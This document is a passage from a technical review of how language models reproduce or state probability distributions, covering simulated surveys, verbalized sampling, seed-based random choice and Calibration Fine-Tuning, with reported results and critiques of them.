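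Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires, and divided the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of people's answers. The ratio was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT 5.6 Sol, 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.93 for Centaur, which was trained on the results of psychology experiments. But Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's average answers, so a study that reported only averages would have ranked it first. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer surveys. Repeated samples reproduced people's preferences under different conditions reasonably well, but not how much the quantities people would buy varied.

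### Adding demographic details or correcting the output

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to bring a model's answers closer to people's. The first adds a demographic detail to the prompt, such as a person's region, income or political views. The second corrects the model's output with a regression trained on real answers. If a model gives an option 60% and only 25% of people choose it, those two numbers form a training example. The regression converts the model's shares into estimates of the human ones, which are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The researchers trained it on some questions and tested it on others.

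The table gives average alignment scores, as percentages, for five models on three surveys.

| Source of the distribution | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, corrected | Demographic prompt | Demographic prompt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five repeated samples | 64.0 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 84.7 |
| Five paraphrased questions | 64.1 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 84.8 |
| Stated distribution | 80.1 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |

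Demographic details changed the averages by at most 2.3 points. Correction improved 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method that the team tried, with an average gain of 16.3%. Between one and ten real answer distributions were usually enough to train the correction.

Part of the gain comes from the noise in the original samples rather than from how well the models represent people's views. With five draws, even a perfect sampler would miss an even four-way split by a total variation distance of 0.32 on average. The results for the World Values Survey are also suspicious. With the plain prompt, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their earlier scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3.

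The most likely explanation is that the correction discarded the models' answers. If a regression finds no useful link between the models' shares and people's, it predicts the same share for every option, and rescaling turns that into an even split. On the American questions, by contrast, Claude 3.5's stated distributions scored 91.7 both before and after correction, so most of the useful information was already in the model's answers.

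Correction also helped some groups and hurt others. For stated distributions, the average score rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Changing a model's weights can also shift errors from one group to another. When Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a Polish model, the groups it matched worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

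Demographic prompts can make a simulated population less realistic. If half the members of each of two equally large parties support a policy, but a model gives 90% support in one party and 10% in the other, its overall figure of 50% is correct but its figure for each party is off by 40 percentage points. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated group differences in this way. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

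Including a group's real answers in the prompt can reduce such stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very likely to read" for a book 25% of the time, compared with 12% among actual Democrats. Adding Democrats' real answers about five other books greatly reduced the gap.

### Draws from which population?

In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) argues that researchers should not treat a model's replies as draws from a human population. Survey researchers select people from a defined group, each with a known chance of being chosen, so they can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. That calculation isn't possible for a model told to answer as a Midwestern farmer, because the model produces text such a farmer might write and no farmers are sampled.

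Collecting more replies from a model narrows the margin of error around the model's own average answer, but doesn't bring that average closer to people's. Suppose 52% of a group supports a policy, and the model answers "yes" 60% of the time, an error of 8 points. After 100 replies, the usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% and includes the true figure. After 10,000 replies, it runs from about 59% to 61% and excludes it.

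A second problem arises when researchers simulate many respondents in one conversation. The order of people in a survey carries no information, so before any new answers come in, the forecast for the 200th person should equal the forecast for the 20th. Madden cites experiments in which the forecasts of GPT-4 and other models drifted as the models added their own output to the prompt. Separate conversations avoid this drift, but they can't correct answers that have the wrong average or vary too little.

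Stated distributions avoid the sampling problem, but they are still estimates. Meister and colleagues asked crowdworkers to estimate the same distributions for the American opinion and book questions. The crowdworkers' average error was 0.250, and GPT-4's was 0.204. Few researchers would replace a survey with crowdworkers' guesses about its results, so doing better than crowdworkers doesn't show that GPT-4's estimates could replace one.

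Madden nevertheless thinks simulated answers can be useful alongside real ones, by helping researchers find badly worded questions before a survey starts or decide which groups to interview more. Madden also describes a method that uses real answers to limit how many simulated answers count toward a result, which keeps the margin of error from becoming too narrow.

Such corrections need real answers, so the main question is whether the model adds anything to them. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a simple table of the most common answer in each demographic group. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the table on American questions, and on international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method.

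But such a table requires real answers to that same question. A new question has none, so the best available estimate may be a model's, corrected with people's answers to older questions. Kambhatla and colleagues' test on unseen questions is close to this situation. Their identical scores on the World Values Survey show why researchers should also score an even split across the answer options on the same questions before they credit the model.

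## The case for stating the distribution instead of drawing from it

In the survey experiments, models usually came closer to people's answers when they wrote out percentages than when they answered as one respondent. Wagner and Abend argue that asking the model to state a percentage is the way to get the probability of any event from it. Someone who wants to know how often a coin lands heads should ask the model for the percentage rather than infer it from how often the model says "heads" or from the probability of that token.

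*Position: Express Your Doubts* calls stating the distribution "second-order prediction", because the model predicts a distribution instead of a single outcome. The abstract published with ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes this as the only theoretically sound method. That is too strong, because the paper allows exceptions. Developers could train a separate probability estimator, or train a base model on text that reports every outcome faithfully. But for most questions, nobody has either of these.

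### Why a single best answer stops being a problem

A model trained to give the best reply will always predict heads for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. But if the question is "What is the probability of heads?", the best reply is "70%", which gives the whole distribution. A model can give that reply every time, even at temperature 0, without losing any information about the distribution.

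Rewards can also train a model to state the true probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and developers penalize the squared difference between the stated probability of heads and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for always stating 70%, compared with 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

The same reasoning applies when a model is unsure of a fact. If its best guess for Mark Bils's date of birth is March 22, 1958, Wagner and Abend would want it to give that date every time and say in words how unsure it is.

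### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write five responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, they ask only for unusual responses, each with a probability below 10%. To get 30 stories, a user sends the prompt six times.

They argue that a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a varied list, with probabilities that resemble the distribution of jokes in the pretraining text.

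As a check, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten replies. The result was a good match with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of only 0.12. Direct requests for a state kept producing California and Texas. However, a user may not want the text distribution. Writers don't mention states in proportion to their populations, for example, so stated probabilities can inherit the biases of the text.

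Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. People also rated how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

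For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had given 92.8% of the valid ones when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

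Coverage doesn't show whether answers appear in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues tested the proportions on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", collecting 100 answers to each. With verbalized sampling, answer frequencies were closer to those in the pretraining text than with a direct request or a plain list, and nearly all the answers were correct. But the team counted how often each answer appeared and ignored the stated probabilities, so the test provides little evidence about whether those probabilities are accurate.

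The method also recovered some of the variety that answers had lost in post-training. Poems by a 70-billion-parameter model had a diversity score of 45.4% before post-training. After training on preferences, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so the model could evidently still produce much of the variety when prompted differently.

More varied output can be useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests without this training, 30.6% after training on problems from direct requests, 34.3% after training on problems from lists, and 36.1% after training on problems from verbalized sampling.

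Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Requesting too many responses in one prompt also lowered quality.

### Rewarding a set of answers

A prompt can only use abilities that the model already has. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write several answers and state its confidence in each. In one example, an underweight patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model answers tuberculosis with 40% confidence, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 30% each.

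The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

reward = Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

*K* is the number of answers, *q*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A further reward for following the format discourages repeated answers.

If only tuberculosis is correct, the reply above scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. If only one of the other two is correct, it scores 0.75. A reply with confidences of 100%, 0% and 0% would score 1 in the first case but only 0.33 in the others. If the true chances are 40%, 30% and 30%, the first reply scores 0.78 on average and the overconfident one scores 0.60.

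The meaning of the confidences depends on the answer key. In the team's medical test, several diagnoses can count as correct for one patient, so each confidence is the chance that a diagnosis is on the accepted list, and the total can exceed 100%. On the reading question, a key that accepted all four answers would push every confidence toward 100%, however often people give each answer. Developers could teach the survey shares with this reward by using one randomly chosen respondent's answer as the key each time. The best confidences for the four answers would then be 50%, 44%, 4% and 2%.

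Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three tasks: diagnosing patients, answering trivia questions with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed, and writing short programs. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer with a confidence, and sampled it three times. The third column below is a score for how many correct answers each set of three contained.

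| Task | Trained to give | Correct answers | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| Trivia | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| Trivia | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programs | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| Programs | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

The model trained to give sets of answers found more correct answers with fewer tokens, because it didn't repeat its reasoning for each one. The single-answer model scored only 0.49 when prompted for three diagnoses. But the first diagnosis was right less often after training for sets, which matters if a doctor or a program acts on that one alone.

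The confidences were accurate on only some tasks. For the first diagnosis, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.01. On trivia it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. The model that gave three answers tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

### Listing what the question could mean

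When a question's wording is ambiguous, like the one about the distance from Cambridge to Boston, a useful reply may not need probabilities. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to list up to five interpretations, each with an answer.

In one of their examples, a passage describes the states that ruled Silesia, a region of central Europe. After asking about Bohemia, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The question could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the one after it (Poland) or the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy Roman Empire). The ideal reply lists all three.

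The reward depends on how many accepted answers a question has:

- If there are several, the reward is recall, the share of the accepted answers that the model gave. Listing two of the three rulers earns 2/3.
- If there is only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Giving the right answer and two needless alternatives earns 1/3.

If the reward measured only recall, the model could do well by always listing five interpretations, so the precision reward is meant to discourage this on clear questions. The training data need only the accepted answers, not written interpretations, and researchers can collect those answers from annotators who disagree.

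The table shows how often the models found every accepted answer to an ambiguous question.

| Test | Same model, prompted | Best prompted model with 235 billion parameters | Trained on example replies | Trained with the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 45.5% | 50.4% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Database queries | 3.8% | 18.3% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Database queries from a new collection | 9.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 49.1% |

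The result on the new collection suggests the model learned something general about ambiguity. Human judges also found that at least 90% of the interpretations fitted the answers given with them. The model's main fault was listing too much. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers matched the accepted one.

Saparina and Lapata also drew separate samples, which did not recover the different interpretations. This supports stating the distribution instead of drawing from it for questions of this kind, at least with a small model. But their lists have no weights, so they don't show what share of users would mean each interpretation.

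### Turning a stated distribution into a draw

A simulated survey respondent or a player in a game has to give one answer per trial, and over many trials the answers have to occur in the right proportions. Once a model has stated the distribution, ordinary software can draw the answers from it.

Suppose the model states the shares for the reading question as 50% magazines, 44% newspapers, 4% road signs and 2% billboards. The software assigns the numbers 0–49 to magazines, 50–93 to newspapers, 94–97 to road signs and 98–99 to billboards. It then uses a random number generator to pick a whole number from 0 to 99. If the number is 94, the answer is "road signs". Over many draws, each answer appears as often as the model stated, regardless of what the model would have chosen by itself.

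If the model can't call a generator, it can use Sakana AI's String Seed of Thought, a prompting method in which the model writes a random string and calculates its choice from the string. Suppose it writes "k7Qz2mXR". Its characters have the standard codes 107, 55, 81, 122, 50, 109, 88 and 82, which add up to 694. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 94, so the answer is again "road signs".

The characters don't have to be perfectly random, because adding them together evens out the remainders. Sakana AI's researchers prove this for equally likely options whose number, *M*, is prime. If the characters are independent, the total variation distance from an even choice is at most

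(√(*M* − 1) / 2) × (2*d*)ⁿ

where *n* is the length of the string and *d* is the distance between the remainders of a single character and an even spread. With five options and *d* = 0.3, the limit is 0.6 after one character and 0.006 after ten. If *d* is 0.5 or more, a longer string doesn't lower the limit. Another of their theorems allows each character to depend on earlier ones, but requires a more complicated calculation than a sum.

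In one test, five models chose between two options with probabilities of 30% and 70%. Measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.117 (the value for always choosing the likelier option) to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.070 to 0.002, about the same as a standard random number generator's. In rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves.

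The method requires correct arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail at it. A larger model can also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character. The draws then reproduce its bias toward certain first characters.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. A program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The model reads the proposal and a description of the target distribution, and replies with T to accept or F to reject. The program repeats this until the model accepts a value.

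The correct chance of accepting a value *x* is *P*(*x*) / (*M* × *Q*(*x*)), where *P* is the target distribution, *Q* is the distribution of the proposals, and *M* is now the largest value of *P*/*Q*. If the target is 75% ones and the proposals are half ones, *P*/*Q* is 1.5 for a 1 and 0.5 for a 0, so *M* is 1.5. The model should then accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. From 150 proposed ones and 150 proposed zeros, it would keep 150 ones and 50 zeros, which gives 75% ones.

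The model still has to decide at random which zeros to accept, but errors in that decision affect the output less. If it accepts a quarter of the zeros instead of a third, the output is 80% ones instead of 75%. An error of about 8 percentage points in the acceptance rate causes an error of only 5 points in the output.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets, ranging from 0% ones to 100% ones, with 100 draws for each. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average total variation distance from the target fell from 0.20 with direct draws to 0.06. Chance alone would have given perfect draws an average of about 0.03.

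One of the model's explanations shows the remaining weakness. The model correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 with probability one third, but then rejected the 0 because one third is less than one half. If it did this every time, it would accept only 1s.

Xiao and colleagues agree that a random number generator is better when one is available. Their method is for models that cannot run code, and for studying how well models handle chance by themselves. But in their experiments a program already supplies the random proposals, and anyone who can run such a program could usually use it to make the whole draw.

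### Objections to stating the distribution

Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities a model states are often poorly calibrated, although they cite evidence that token probabilities are worse. They argue that errors in stated probabilities come from the model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Removing a bias toward heads from a model's text predictions, by contrast, would require different data or a different training loss. They also suggest having the language model build a formal statistical model of the question and calculate the probabilities from that.

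This is a good reason to train models to state probabilities, but it doesn't make the probabilities they state today reliable. Puri and colleagues directly rewarded their model for accurate confidences, and it still overstated its chances of being right on trivia questions. Someone who relies on stated probabilities needs to check them against known outcomes on similar questions.

Another objection is that no one can list every possible story with its probability. Wagner and Abend accept this and propose choosing in stages, for example by selecting a character or topic before writing the text. If the choices are independent, a model can describe all 1,000 combinations of ten settings, ten main characters and ten plots with only 30 probabilities. If some plots suit only some settings, it needs separate plot probabilities for each setting.

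String Seed of Thought can lead a model to work in a similar way. For creative requests, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a template and used different parts of its random string to fill in the details. On a test of open-ended requests, the average number of distinct responses out of eight rose from 4.7 to 6.2, and the usefulness score also rose. However, there is no stated distribution of whole stories to compare the results with.

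Stating a distribution also doesn't change how the model makes choices itself. GPT-4o could be given a 70/30 instruction and still choose the likelier option every time. Wagner and Abend answer that a model asked for a random number can report the probabilities and leave the draw to something else. That works when somebody has noticed that a choice should be random. But Gemini models too often made C the correct answer when they wrote multiple-choice questions, and nobody had asked them for a distribution of answer positions.

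Finally, some uses need one natural reply. A person practicing a negotiation doesn't want five possible responses with percentages after every sentence. Software can hide the list and show only the response it selects, but the model still has to generate the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model playing the potential donor wrote several candidate replies, and the software picked one at random, either with equal chances or using the probabilities the model had stated. The amounts donated were closer to those in real conversations than when the model wrote a single reply. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the real conversations. The simulated donors still used more complex language than people did.

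## The case for training models to sample correctly

Stating a distribution doesn't help when nobody can list the answers, as with "Tell me a random city", or when nobody has noticed that a choice should be random. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues therefore argue in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) that models should learn to make these random choices themselves.

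Log loss rewards accurate probabilities, so a model trained on examples in the right proportions should learn to produce answers in those proportions. The practical value of this training depends on how well the skill carries over to prompts outside the training set.

### An early attempt with numbers and names

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) trained three assistants with 7 to 13 billion parameters to give more varied answers. Before the training, two of them answered "five" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

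For each prompt, the researchers listed valid answers with a target probability for each. They then minimized the log loss on whole answers, weighting each answer by its target probability.

After training, all three models chose almost evenly among the ten numbers. The team also trained them on 200 first names drawn from US birth records. In 1,000 requests for a random name, Llama-2 gave 129 different names before this training and 490 afterward. Most of the 490 were not among the 200 it was trained on. A sample from the birth records contained 714 different names.

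In a harder test, the team trained Llama-2 on six kinds of short answer (names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and then had it write 1,000 biographies of fictional people, a task it had not practiced. For comparison, they trained another version on 210 sets of biographical details with a roughly even balance of genders, birth years and birthplaces.

| In 1,000 biographies | Original model | Trained on the six other tasks | Trained on balanced details |
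|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96.6% | 76.2% | 48.7% |
| Most common birth year | 76.4% | 21.1% | 3.9% |
| Most common first name | 28.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% |

Training on other tasks made the biographies much more varied, but three quarters were still about women. The model had learned to vary its answers, but not the right proportions for this task. It wrote about nearly equal numbers of men and women only after training on examples that were evenly split between them.

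### Calibration Fine-Tuning

In each training prompt, Baldelli and colleagues name a mathematical distribution, give its parameters and ask for exactly one random number. They call this training Calibration Fine-Tuning and compare two versions of it.

The soft-target version gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the target has three answers, "12" with a probability of 50%, "3" with 30% and "1" with 20%, and that each digit is one token. The researchers arrange the answers in a tree that branches wherever two answers differ. At each branch,

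target for a token = (total probability of the answers that continue with that token) / (total probability of the answers that reach the branch)

| Written so far | Targets for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1" 70%, "3" 30% |
| "1" | "2" 71.4%, end of answer 28.6% |
| "12" | End of answer 100% |
| "3" | End of answer 100% |

Two of the answers begin with "1", so the target for "1" as the first token is 50% + 20% = 70%. After "1", the target for "2" is 50/70, or 71.4%. Multiplying these two targets gives the original probability, since 0.70 × 0.714 = 0.50. The end of the answer counts as a token so that the model can stop at "1" some of the time and go on to "12" at other times.

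To train the model, the software draws one answer from the target, such as "12", and follows its path through the tree. At each branch it computes the KL divergence between the target and the model's next-token distribution, then averages these divergences over the path to get the loss. If the target probabilities at the first branch are 70% for "1" and 30% for "3", and the model's are 90% and 10%, the divergence there is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15.

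The hard-target version doesn't need the tree. The software draws answers from the target and trains the model on them with ordinary log loss, as if a person had written them. Each training example contains one answer, so the model learns the proportions from many draws. Baldelli and colleagues used 32 draws for each prompt. In the example, "1" would come up about six times on average, but could easily come up four or nine times.

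For continuous distributions, such as the bell curve, both versions round the answers to five decimal places and limit how many different values they use. Training leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only small matrices added to them. On four graphics processors, the soft-target version took a median of 1.8 minutes per model and the hard-target version took 18 minutes.

### New parameters and new families

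The experiment covered 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, all already trained as assistants. The training prompts covered 24 families of distributions, such as the bell curve and the exponential distribution, in 1,988 combinations of family and parameter values. The team tested the models on parameter values outside the training range and on 12 families left out of training. Some of the new families resemble the training families, but one has four separate peaks, and no training family has more than one peak inside its range. Another is a choice among six numbers with probabilities stated in the prompt.

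For each test prompt, the team drew 1,000 numbers and measured the Wasserstein distance between them and the target distribution. They divided this distance by the width of the target's central 90% range, so an error of 0.10 means the draws were off by a tenth of that width on average. The table gives the median error across families for four of the models.

| Model | New families: before | Soft | Hard | New parameters: before | Soft | Hard |
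|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Across all 12 models, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. (A few extremely large numbers roughly double GPT-OSS-20B's error before training.) In the three larger models, the remaining error is greater on new families than on new parameters, so part of what they learned is specific to the families they were trained on. They are also still far from perfect, since a perfect sampler would have an error of only about 0.01 with 1,000 draws from an even or bell-shaped distribution.

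The models had not simply memorized the wording of the training prompts. Baldelli and colleagues reworded 18 of the test prompts in three ways, for example by adding a sentence about the weather. Before soft-target training, Qwen3-14B's average KL divergence from the target was 4.1 with the original wording. After training, it was between 0.33 and 0.36 with every wording. For all 12 models, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it.

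The soft-target version had only 189 training steps, compared with 1,988 for the other version. When four models received about 2,000 steps of soft-target training, the two versions sampled equally well. So developers don't need exact probabilities for every token, because ordinary training examples can teach a model to sample if the answers occur in the right proportions.

The shapes of the target distributions seem to matter more than the training method. Baldelli and colleagues also trained four models on the lists of answers from the 2024 study. Those lists give every answer the same weight, so the models were trained to vary their answers but never to follow an uneven distribution. Even with seven times as many training steps, their divergence from the mathematical targets was 2.7 to 5.7 times as high as with soft-target training.

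### Why temperature cannot do the same job

Changing the temperature takes much less compute than training, but it can't correct a model that ranks the answers wrongly. A temperature of *T* raises the ratio of two answers' probabilities to the power 1/*T*, so a ratio below 1 can approach 1 but never exceed it.

One question in the Pew surveys asks how much priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54% of people chose "a top priority", 34% "an important, but not a top priority", 8% "a lower priority" and 4% "should not be done". Suppose a model gives these answers 30%, 60%, 7% and 3%. Its total variation distance from the survey is 0.26. The temperature that minimizes this distance is about 1.5, which changes the model's shares to 31%, 50%, 12% and 7% and lowers the distance only to 0.23. At very high temperatures all four shares approach 25%, and the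 distance rises to 0.38. Any distribution that ranks the second answer above the first is at least 0.10 from the survey.

Baldelli and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on the original models. At a temperature of 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model did worse than both trained versions in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen model and the smallest Gemma model.

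Prompting has limits too. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) used an optimization method to search for prompts that would make a model output a chosen next-token distribution. The results were closest for targets with very low or very high entropy, and targets from another language model were easier to match than random ones. String Seed of Thought avoids this problem by having the model calculate its choice, but the model has to follow the procedure. In tests by Baldelli and colleagues, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's error on new parameters from 0.77 to 0.31, compared with 0.06 for soft-target training. Qwen3-8B produced a valid number in only 3% of its attempts with String Seed of Thought.

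### From numbers to words

Calibration Fine-Tuning trains models only on numbers, so a request for a random city or animal is a new kind of task. The team wrote 102 such requests and sampled each one 100 times. Before training, about 11% of Qwen3-14B's answers to a request were distinct. Training raised this share to 49% with soft targets and 36% with hard targets. The share rose for nine of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

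These figures measure variety, but there is no agreed rate at which a random city should be Paris. A request for a random day of the week is more informative because the natural target is one seventh for each day, or about 14%. Qwen3-14B returned Wednesday 80% of the time before training and about 40% afterward, which is an improvement but still nearly three times the target.

Some of the added variety comes from mistakes. When the team asked for the best car to buy in 2023, one of GPT-OSS-20B's answers after hard-target training was a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", which combines the names of two rival companies. On NoveltyBench, which scores sets of ten replies by how different and useful they are, eight models improved under both versions of the training. But GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets, even though its replies became more varied.

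Baldelli and colleagues also asked the models to write 1,000 medical exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For Qwen3-14B, the total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to 0.18 with soft targets and 0.19 with hard targets. A perfect sampler would have a distance of about 0.02 by chance alone. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, from 0.07 to 0.19 with either kind of target. GPT-OSS-20B seemed to do best, with a distance of 0.06 after soft-target training, but only 21% of its questions then had the required format, down from 100% before training.

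A plausible explanation is that the training teaches two things that carry over to different degrees. The models learn to follow a distribution that the prompt specifies, which works for new distributions described in a similar way. They also learn to spread their answers more widely, which affects many other requests. But a model can't learn from practice with bell curves how common each answer should be when the prompt gives no proportions.

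### Training on people's answers

To reproduce a survey, a model needs information about people as well as the ability to sample. Jo tested whether training on real survey results can supply that information, using Llama-3.2-1B, an assistant with about one billion parameters. For Pew's multiple-choice questions, the target probability for each answer letter was the share of people who chose that option. Jo used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to choose the best version of the model, and 15% to test that version on unseen questions.

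| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | Questions measured |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | All |
| Best single temperature | 0.17 | All |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 | All |
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | Unseen |

The split was random, so comparing the unseen questions with the full set is reasonable. Choosing a temperature for each question did slightly better than fine-tuning, but it requires knowing the survey results in advance. The trained model did better than the best single temperature. Because a very high temperature makes all answers about equally likely, this comparison also covers the case of spreading probability evenly, so the model had probably learned something about which answers people prefer.

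The game-show questions were harder because the model had to come up with the answers as well as weight them. Jo built trees of answer tokens like those in Calibration Fine-Tuning, and gave the first token extra weight in the loss because the later tokens depend on it. Jo used only a tenth of the questions for training because computing power was limited.

On unseen questions, the average total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The model gave no answer that matched any survey answer on about 30% of the questions before training and on 20% after. The distance was 0.60 even on the training questions. Some of the remaining error may come from the measurement, which used software to decide which answers meant the same thing and allowed only the six most probable tokens at each step.

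Jo also collected more Pew surveys, trained on one topic at a time, and tested the model on seven others. Results improved for all but one pair of topics. The largest gains came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology and testing on its effects on culture. Jo attributes this to opinions on these topics being related.

That could account for the largest gains, but nearly every topic helped nearly every other, which suggests a more general cause as well. The model may have learned how widely people usually spread their answers over four or five options, whatever the subject. To separate the two effects, one could choose the best temperature on the training topic and apply it to the new one. Any further gain from fine-tuning would be better evidence that the model had learned about people's opinions.

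A developer who has survey results could instead correct the model's output without changing the model itself, as Kambhatla and colleagues did, so its other abilities would not be at risk.

### Other training objectives

A survey of a few people gives only a rough target for training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained models to reproduce how people's judgments vary, for example when five people decide whether one sentence follows from another. With only five answers, the observed shares must be multiples of 20%. To keep the model from fitting the noise in such a small sample, they repeatedly looked for the distribution near the observed one that the model matched worst, and trained the model on that.

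Their loss combines the KL divergence from people's judgments, with weight *α*, and log loss on the most common judgment, with weight 1 − *α*. They add the log loss to make training more stable, but it also changes what the model learns. Leaving aside the search for nearby distributions, the combined loss is lowest at

*q* = *α* × (people's shares) + (1 − *α*) × (100% for the most common judgment)

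If people split 60/40 and *α* is 0.8, the method trains the model toward a 68/32 split. The method preserves much more of the disagreement than training only on the most common judgment, but its target is more one-sided than people's actual judgments unless *α* is 1.

In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) aim to match the style and form of human replies rather than how often each answer occurs. They group English and Chinese replies by language, type of conversation and length, and give every group equal weight in training. They then train on preferences and penalize replies whose features fall outside the usual human range for the group. One of the two stages had the best overall score in seven of eight combinations of model and language.

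The penalty doesn't require variety, because a model that always wrote the same typical reply would stay inside the range. Consistent with this, the preference stage lowered a measure of how closely the whole set of replies resembled human ones in all eight combinations. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in English, the measure fell from 0.94 to 0.85. These models had at most about three billion parameters.

### What the training damages

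Training on distributions can harm abilities unrelated to chance. Baldelli and colleagues tested their 12 models on 100 arithmetic word problems, and the average score fell after both soft-target and hard-target training. GPT-OSS-20B solved 62% of the problems before training, 2% after soft-target training and 3% after hard-target training. The harm is not inevitable, since Qwen3-14B improved from 86% to 90% with soft targets and 88% with hard targets.

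After training with soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary writing at least as well as before. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because every training example is a bare number with no reasoning before it, so a model may get into the habit of answering immediately. But Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 69% to 48% after 189 steps of soft-target training and was back at 69% when the training ran for about 2,000 steps, which complicates this explanation.

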